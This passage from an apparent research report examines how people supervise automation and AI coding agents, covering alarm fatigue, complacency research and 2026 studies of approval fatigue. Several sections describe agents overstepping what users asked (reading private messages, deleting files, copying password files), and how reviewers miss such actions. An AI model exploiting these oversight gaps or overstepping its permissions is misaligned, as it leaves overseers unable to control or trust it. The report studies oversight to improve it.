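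Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, questioned the assumption behind all of this, that people who miss a failure should have been checking more. A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever fails least often. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a miss does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

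The earlier example shows that they have a point. The tool left 933 processes without an alert, and two of them had a real problem. At five minutes each, reading all 933 would take about 78 hours, or 39 hours for each problem found. If a problem usually takes an operator less than 39 hours to fix, the operator should leave the silent processes unread. But if a missed problem could lead to a break-in at another company, the operator should read at least some of them.

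The same reasoning applies to the evidence people demand when problems are rare. In signal detection theory, the mathematics behind the distinction between sensitivity and criterion, the best policy is to report a problem when

(likelihood of the evidence if the process is harmful) ÷ (likelihood of the evidence if it is harmless) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where p is the share of processes that are harmful. Suppose both errors cost the same. If half of all processes are harmful, the right-hand side is 1, and the operator should report whatever looks more likely harmful than not. If two in 1,000 are harmful, it is 499, and the operator should ignore all but overwhelming evidence. So people who become stricter as problems get rarer are doing something sensible. They go wrong if they forget that a miss can cost far more than a false alarm. If it costs 499 times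 as much, the right-hand side returns to 1.

The experiments only partly answer Moray and Inagaki's argument. The 1993 study measured how many failures people noticed but not how often they should have looked, so it can't show whether anyone looked too rarely. Skitka's results are more informative. If the students with the aid had sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have done better at that task, but they didn't. They also found the work just as hard as the students without the aid did, so it's hard to see what they gained by following instructions that the gauges contradicted.

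The most direct answer comes from a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey. They recorded which information 24 people looked up before accepting an aid's diagnosis in a simulated plant, and compared it with the information a proper check required. Participants looked up too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. So complacency in Moray and Inagaki's strict sense exists, at least in a laboratory where the right amount of checking is known.

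Operators of AI agents usually don't know how often they should check. Working that out requires the share of processes that are harmful, the tool's miss rate and the harm a miss would cause, and operators rarely have any of these figures. A long quiet spell makes all three look smaller than they may be. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore justifies checking a small share of processes when an organisation has chosen to do so after estimating these figures. It is a much weaker justification when an operator has drifted into the practice without estimating anything.

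### What the word "complacency" explains

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, researchers on safety and human error, made a more basic objection in 2004. They called complacency a folk model, a familiar word that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. An investigator finds that a crew missed a warning, calls the crew complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason they missed it. No evidence could prove this explanation wrong, because the only sign of complacency is the missed warning.

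Official definitions have encouraged the confusion. According to Gawron, the US system for reporting aviation incidents defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. That definition combines a feeling, a behaviour and a judgement that the operator's assumption was unjustified. The behaviour can occur without the feeling, since Skitka's students had doubts about the aid and still checked too little. Gawron also reports an analysis of aviation incidents in which the most common reason for failing to monitor was distraction by another task, which "complacency" describes poorly.

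The objection is weaker against the laboratory research, where complacency means a measurable shortfall in checking. Researchers made the testable predictions that people would notice fewer failures when automation was steady and other work competed for attention, and that the difference would disappear when monitoring was the only task. The attention account also gives designers something to change, such as how much other work the operator has or whether the log appears next to the tool's advice.

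After an incident, though, Dekker and Hollnagel are mostly right. The published record doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff in June 2026 or Knight's staff in 2012 were complacent. OpenAI's staff looked at the evidence and concluded that the run could continue, which resembles a strict decision criterion more than a failure to check. At Knight, leaving the emails unread may have been a reasonable habit that failed badly once.

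## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who answer them?

It makes sense to ignore a stream of automatic messages, as Knight's staff did, if almost none of them matter. The key figure for alerts is the chance that any one is real, which researchers call the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of processes that are harmful; the detection rate, d, which is the share of harmful processes that the tool flags; and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of harmless processes that it flags.

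chance that an alert is real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The part before the division sign counts harmful processes that raise an alert, and the part after it counts all processes that raise one.

Suppose a tool checks 10,000 running processes, 10 of which are harmful, and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 or 10 harmful processes and raise about 500 false alarms, so under 2% of its alerts will be real.

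Catching all ten harmful processes would hardly help, because the share of real alerts would still be about 2%. For half of the alerts to be real, the tool would have to flag only one harmless process in a thousand instead of one in twenty. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly false.

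Operators see a tool's alerts, and sometimes what came of them, but not its detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the same tool can look excellent in one place and useless in another. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm system that caught 80% of faulty products and also flagged 40% of good ones. One alarm in ten was real when about 5% of the products were faulty, compared with nine in ten when about 82% were faulty.

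Reading the 509 or so alerts in the example at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, or four and a half hours for each harmful process found. That may be worthwhile, but nobody has 42 hours in an emergency. An operator who reads the alerts in no particular order will go through nearly fifty false alarms, on average, before reaching a real one.

### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital staff have dealt with frequent false alarms for decades. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms,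 all of types the hospital thought important enough to sound aloud, and judged 88.8% of them false.

A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's leads, set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined. Another had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the monitor was set to sound above 130. Nobody changed the setting, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

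True alarms rarely required treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, when guidelines recommend treatment, so a nurse who ignored all 168 alarms would have been right more than nine times in ten. The 12 longer episodes were all life-threatening. They came from six patients, five of whom died.

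Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses answered them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured nurses' responses in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They placed up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off.

One study of hospital monitors counted an alarm as valid if the monitor had read the patient correctly, and as actionable if it also called for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. More accurate monitors would therefore have removed only some of the interruptions. Alerts about AI agents can also be valid but not actionable, for example when a tool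 correctly reports hacking that is part of a test, as in ExploitGym.

The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no nurse or doctor was in the room. They timed how long a nurse took to come in or look through the window, and compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
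|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more false alarms as after fewer than 30, though the figure for 80 or more is based on only 27 alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses got slower. After two hours with many false alarms, one alarm in ten went unanswered for more than an hour.

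Alarm fatigue could explain this, but a nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms may instead be busier than usual, or may already know that a loose sensor is to blame. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and they claimed only an association. The later *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

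Slow or missing answers to alarms can be fatal, but nobody knows how often, because hospitals under-report such events. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died, according to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation. The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in these events, so the 80 deaths include some with other causes. The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) reports that a US government database held more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

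Drew and colleagues recount a death that the American press covered in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Government investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the death. Their reasoning resembles what Dekker and Hollnagel objected to in explanations based on "complacency", since the only evidence of alarm fatigue was the missed alarms it was meant to explain.

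Newer studies confirm that staff face many alarms but don't settle how those alarms affect them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 monitor alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited a minute before responding would usually have found that the alarm had stopped, and that experience can quickly teach nurses to wait. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review of research, describes nurses with several patients who have to choose between alarms that sound together, much as an operator with many agents does. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms.

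### Alarm floods in control rooms

Alarms can overwhelm people even when all of them are true. In a chemical plant, one blocked pipe can raise the level in one vessel, lower the pressure in the next and upset the temperature in a third, and each change sets off its own alarm. The base-rate formula is little help here because the alarms share a cause. The operator has to work out which alarm points to that cause.

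The explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 are a standard example. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists several failures that made one another worse. The control system showed a shut valve as open. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, much as Knight's staff left the router connected. The alarms came when operators most needed to notice that the valve reading was wrong, though the alarms didn't cause the explosion.

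Engineers now set numerical limits on alarms. A guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The guide is based on the American standard ISA-18.2 and on guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. An article by Emerson, which sells control systems, reports that EEMUA's guide, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 all give 12 new alarms an hour as the highest average an operator can manage in normal operation.

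These limits carry some official weight. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* recognises the British version of IEC 62682 as good practice, and EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, reached its fourth edition in 2024. But according to Emerson, the committees based their targets largely on participating companies' practical experience. The limit of 12 alarms an hour is therefore what experienced engineers consider bearable rather than a measured limit of human attention.

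A limit of twelve alarms an hour allows five minutes for each, the same time this report's examples assume for reading an alert. At that rate the 509 alerts from 10,000 processes would again take 42 hours, and they would be an alarm flood if they arrived together. The operator in the earlier example who gets 120 approval prompts an hour from twenty agents is at ten times the limit, though a prompt may need less work than a refinery alarm. The San Francisco monitors sounded about eight times an hour per bed, so a nurse with two patients would also be over the limit.

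### Dulled senses or learned odds

Where false alarms are frequent, slow or missing responses have at least two possible causes. The term "alarm fatigue" suggests desensitisation, in which people notice or react to each new alarm less after repeated alarms. People may also have learned how often alarms are false, and respond about as often as responding has proved worthwhile.

Evidence that people learn how likely an alarm is to be true comes from Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all of the alarms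 or nearly none.

Probability matching takes account of the evidence, but it isn't the best strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true. A person who responds to a random 75% of them will be right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while a person who responds to all of them will be right 75% of the time. If a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the case for responding to all of them is stronger, and a mixture is still not the best strategy. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who match are reluctant to ignore alarms outright, so they compromise between responding to alarms and doing their other work.

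Their own experiments used a simulated chemical plant. Students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while containers of product passed a checkpoint, about six a minute, each with a red or green light. The students had five seconds to send a container back for rework or let it through. They earned points for right decisions and lost as many for wrong ones, and the researchers told them beforehand how reliable the lights were. The alarm system was the same for everyone, but the share of faulty containers varied, so the share of red lights that were real ranged from 10% to 90%.

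In the first experiment, students couldn't check whether a red light was correct. When 10% of the alarms were real, students responded to about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the session. When 70% or more were real, they responded to almost all. Among the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to all. That is far more all-or-nothing behaviour than Bliss and colleagues saw.

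The number of alarms can't explain this result. Based on the published detection and false-alarm rates, the students whose alarms were mostly false would have seen about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and those whose alarms were mostly real would have seen about 73. The group with fewer alarms ignored more of them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people became less responsive simply because alarms sounded often.

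In the second experiment, a different group of 80 students could look up the true state of a container. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. Hardly any of them ignored alarms. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, the students checked almost all of them and made the right decision on 98%. But they did less of their other work. In the three groups whose alarms were real half the time or less, students completed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In a fourth experiment, which added another task, the workload did affect the result.

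False alarms didn't make the students doubt the green lights, though. In the first experiment, all the students whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time relied on them, no matter how many of their red lights were false. An operator who has stopped trusting a tool's alerts may therefore still assume all is well when it gives no alert.

These students spent only a short session in the laboratory, so the experiments can't rule out that months of alarms dull people. Studies of real work would need to separate the effect of the number of alarms from the effect of the share that are real. If desensitisation is the cause, people should respond more slowly to every kind of alarm as alarms become more frequent, even when the share of real ones stays the same. If they have instead learned the odds, they should still respond quickly to the kinds that are usually serious. A company could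 check this by comparing response times across types of alert in its own security records.

Nurses do seem to distinguish urgent alarms from others. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, a report on the 2017 video study, says that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that in another study of children's wards, nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that nothing more was needed.

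Long exposure may still matter, and the 2017 study suggested that it might affect response times more than recent alarms do. A survey of 70 German intensive care nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is slight evidence against desensitisation, but the survey was small and the nurses rated their own fatigue.

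On balance, the evidence suggests that people ignore alarms because they have learned how often the alarms are false, rather than because their senses have dulled. When half or more of the alarms were false, many of the students who couldn't check them ignored them, but hardly any of those who could check ignored theirs, although they saw just as many false ones. This behaviour is still unsafe, because a nurse who has correctly learned that 99% of a ward's alarms need no action will be slow to reach the patient whose alarm does.

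### Air traffic controllers who didn't stop responding

The best-known counterexample comes from American air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft may get too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. They expected controllers at centres with more false alerts to miss true ones or respond to them late (the "cry wolf" effect).

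In one study, air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

This fits the plant experiments quite well. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so they can check an alert against what they already know, as the students in the second experiment could. Also, more than half of the alerts were real. According to Manzey and colleagues, Getty and colleagues had found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real and clearly more slowly when 25% were.

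The finding may not extend to tools with far more false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of the warnings about aircraft flying too low between airports were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over West Africa in 11 months, and experts classed 313 of them as false. With only two real alerts, response times could not show whether the controllers had stopped taking alerts seriously.

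Operators of AI agents are in a worse position than the American controllers. They don't have every agent in view, and reading a log takes minutes, whereas the students could check an alarm in eight to 14 seconds. With 2% of alerts real and no quick way to check them, the operators are more like the students in the first plant experiment for whom only 10% of alarms were real, and who left most of them unanswered.

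## How closely do people check AI agents in practice?

An agent that asks for approval waits for a reply, so developers can't ignore its prompts the way the students in the plant experiment ignored false alarms. Instead, they may approve prompts without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people do this and what they miss.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

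The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why most users would no longer see approval prompts by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered the agent's approval prompts in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

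The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, an AI reviewer that judges an action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the disagreements, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
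| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little to the automatic check. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, which is a lower rate than they managed overall. Using both checks together would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

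With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It's less clear how well the testers represent working operators. They had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the commands than a developer whose own database is at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic calls the testers professional but doesn't say how many could read a shell command well enough to see what it would do.

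The decline from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester was shown one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomised where in the session the command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. People who get through 50 prompts in a session may click faster than people who get through ten, and might have approved the command at any point. The decline is plausible given the findings of attention research, but some of it may come from differences between the testers.

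Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers and auto mode blocked harmless commands during the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. However, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026. Anthropic concedes in the same article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August study measured typical reviewers, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify when it published the results. Still, these weaknesses would have to account for a more than sixfold difference for the testers to have matched auto mode.

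Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the result. People missed 30% of the rarest tools in Wolfe's picture searches, whereas these testers missed 86% of commands that Anthropic considered obvious. Many of them probably didn't read the prompt, and others may have read it without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which describes this second problem, analysed 290 incident reports and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, since prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

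### A setting in which people blocked more

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, so they weren't studying the requests at length.

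Some of the actions they let through may not have been mistakes. About 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About 35% let it read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. More than a third of the actions were improper, so checking often turned up a problem. The session ended after 18 prompts. A developer who approves shell commands all afternoon has none of these advantages, though the two studies differ in too many ways to show which mattered most.

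### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Its March article gave 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the users, in their habits or in how approvals were counted.

Many people may be clicking by reflex, as the company infers from this high rate, but the rate can't confirm it because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that users turn down 3% of the harmless ones because they want the work done differently. A careful user who blocks 95% of the harmful requests will approve 96.9% of all requests, and a careless user who blocks 5% of them will approve 97.0%. Tracking approval rates would not distinguish these two users, though the careless one lets through 19 times as many harmful actions. The planted commands in the 1,053-tester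 study are more informative because Anthropic knew the right answer.

The approval rate does show that people nearly always say yes to the prompts, and evidence from alarms suggests that people in this position learn to answer without looking. People who review code written by agents may develop the same habit. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), the approval rate of repeat reviewers rose from 27.9% at the lowest level of experience to 42.4% at the highest, while the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But the more experienced reviewers also took longer, perhaps because their backlogs had grown, and better code from the agents would produce a similar rise in approvals.

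Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, against 3% of its requests for single actions, so they are willing to disagree with the agent. But a plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work begins, when changing course is easy. The choice of plan is also partly a matter of taste, since a task can have several good ones. The 39% therefore doesn't mean that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

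Users' settings are better evidence of their habits, because each one reflects a choice to stop seeing certain prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about a percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, so approval fatigue was not the problem in those sessions.

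Anthropic also had a model check real sessions from May and June 2026, all flagged by its safety system, for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the system flagged auto-mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the gap would appear even if both modes were equally safe.

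### What developers say about their own habits

Surveys can reach people working on their own projects, but they depend on honest answers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about approval, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

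Most of them (76.6%) checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on risky requests is sensible, but it depends on noticing which requests are risky, and someone who approves by default may not read far enough to do that.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. They were most cautious about letting agents read passwords and other secrets, but 21% still often approved this without close review. For internet access and connected tools, the figure was 36%.

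Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action with little or no checking, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an action can do damage that never appears there. For example, a developer could read every line of a finished program without learning that the agent copied a password file while writing it.

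Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Those aware of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve freely run into more incidents. Skitka's students similarly knew that their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more freely than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

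Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. This may be because a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, but people who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

People are expected to answer an approval prompt in seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch problems when they have more time. They had 36 people who knew some Python each use a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, visibly broken in another and silently flawed in the third. Because everyone saw all three kinds of output (a within-subject design), differences between the kinds can't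 come from differences between groups of people.

Participants had to get each function past a set of automatic checks before handing it over. The visibly broken code failed with a comment that identified the problem, but the silently flawed code passed, as the correct code did. In a billing task, for example, the silently flawed code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

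People easily identified the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task.

Participants were, on average, nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect got through, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator who re-checks only the decisions that felt doubtful would therefore skip most of the bad ones.

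The participants weren't idle. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt to check the work got.

| How far the checking got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects in other ways.) The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. This looks like diligent review to an observer or in a log of clicks. In the billing task, testing one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, but someone had to think of trying it.

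Skilled programmers did better, with the six beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when people caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but part of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught a defect. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught.

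After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They targeted their checks and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Their confidence matched their performance no better than before.

A visible failure also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, though here a single success may have been enough to reduce checking. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

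The study probably makes ordinary review look better than it is. Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, while operators encounter problems far less often. Participants also had only one short function to review and no other work waiting. However, some participants checked less because nothing was at stake, and one told the researchers that they would check more if the task were serious.

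### Approving less and interrupting more

All this evidence concerns people who judge a request or a result that an agent presents to them. Experienced users seem to move towards letting the agent work without asking, and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions from February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more frequent with experience, rising from 5% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

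If people were simply losing interest, automatic approvals and interruptions shouldn't rise together. Anthropic's explanation is that users change their method as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. On this view, a high rate of automatic approval doesn't mean that nobody is supervising. It could even be an improvement, because users can focus on the few moments that need attention instead of hundreds of harmless prompts.

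There are other ways to read the same numbers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summed up the finding as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Some of the increase in interruptions may be substitution, since users who have turned off the prompts can't object by rejecting one and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more input whatever the style of supervision. Anthropic doesn't report how often people interrupt in the automatically approved sessions alone, so the averages could also come from some experienced users watching closely and interrupting a lot while others turned off the prompts and stopped watching.

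An outside dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that users stay involved. It contains almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected its work or reported that something had failed. The rates were much the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code. The developers had chosen to share their logs, so they may be more engaged than most.

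But pushing back after a turn is too late if the agent has already deleted something, and people mostly interrupt for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's data, they interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

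An agent that doesn't ask for approval may also finish before the user understands what it is doing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate a computer screen, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants, each watching a single agent, said they switched between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

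Letting an agent run and interrupting it when needed may well keep it on course better than approving every step. Nobody can yet say whether it is also better for catching a rare dangerous action. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the harmful actions they stopped or came too late to stop, and its experiment with planted commands tested only people who were answering prompts.

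## Does urgency make operators rely more on the tool?

Many developers approve an agent's commands without reading them, even when they have no deadline. Operators handling an incident do have one. Psychologists have studied deadlines mostly by giving people a few seconds for each decision and a tool that suggests an answer. People in a hurry usually rely on the tool more, though often only a little more. Whether they also make worse decisions depends a good deal on whether the tool is better than a hurried person.

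### What people skip when time is short

Time pressure harms judgement even without a tool. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with a target that ranged from ten seconds a pair down to two. Accuracy fell under pressure, but the target at which it started to fall varied from eight seconds to two. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, found a decline at a target of four seconds in a similar task. People can apparently speed up somewhat before they lose much accuracy.

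One reason for the losses is that hurried people look at less. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image and tracked their search through mouse movements. People searched less under time pressure and also when a highly reliable tool advised them, so a hurried operator with a reliable tool has two reasons to search less.

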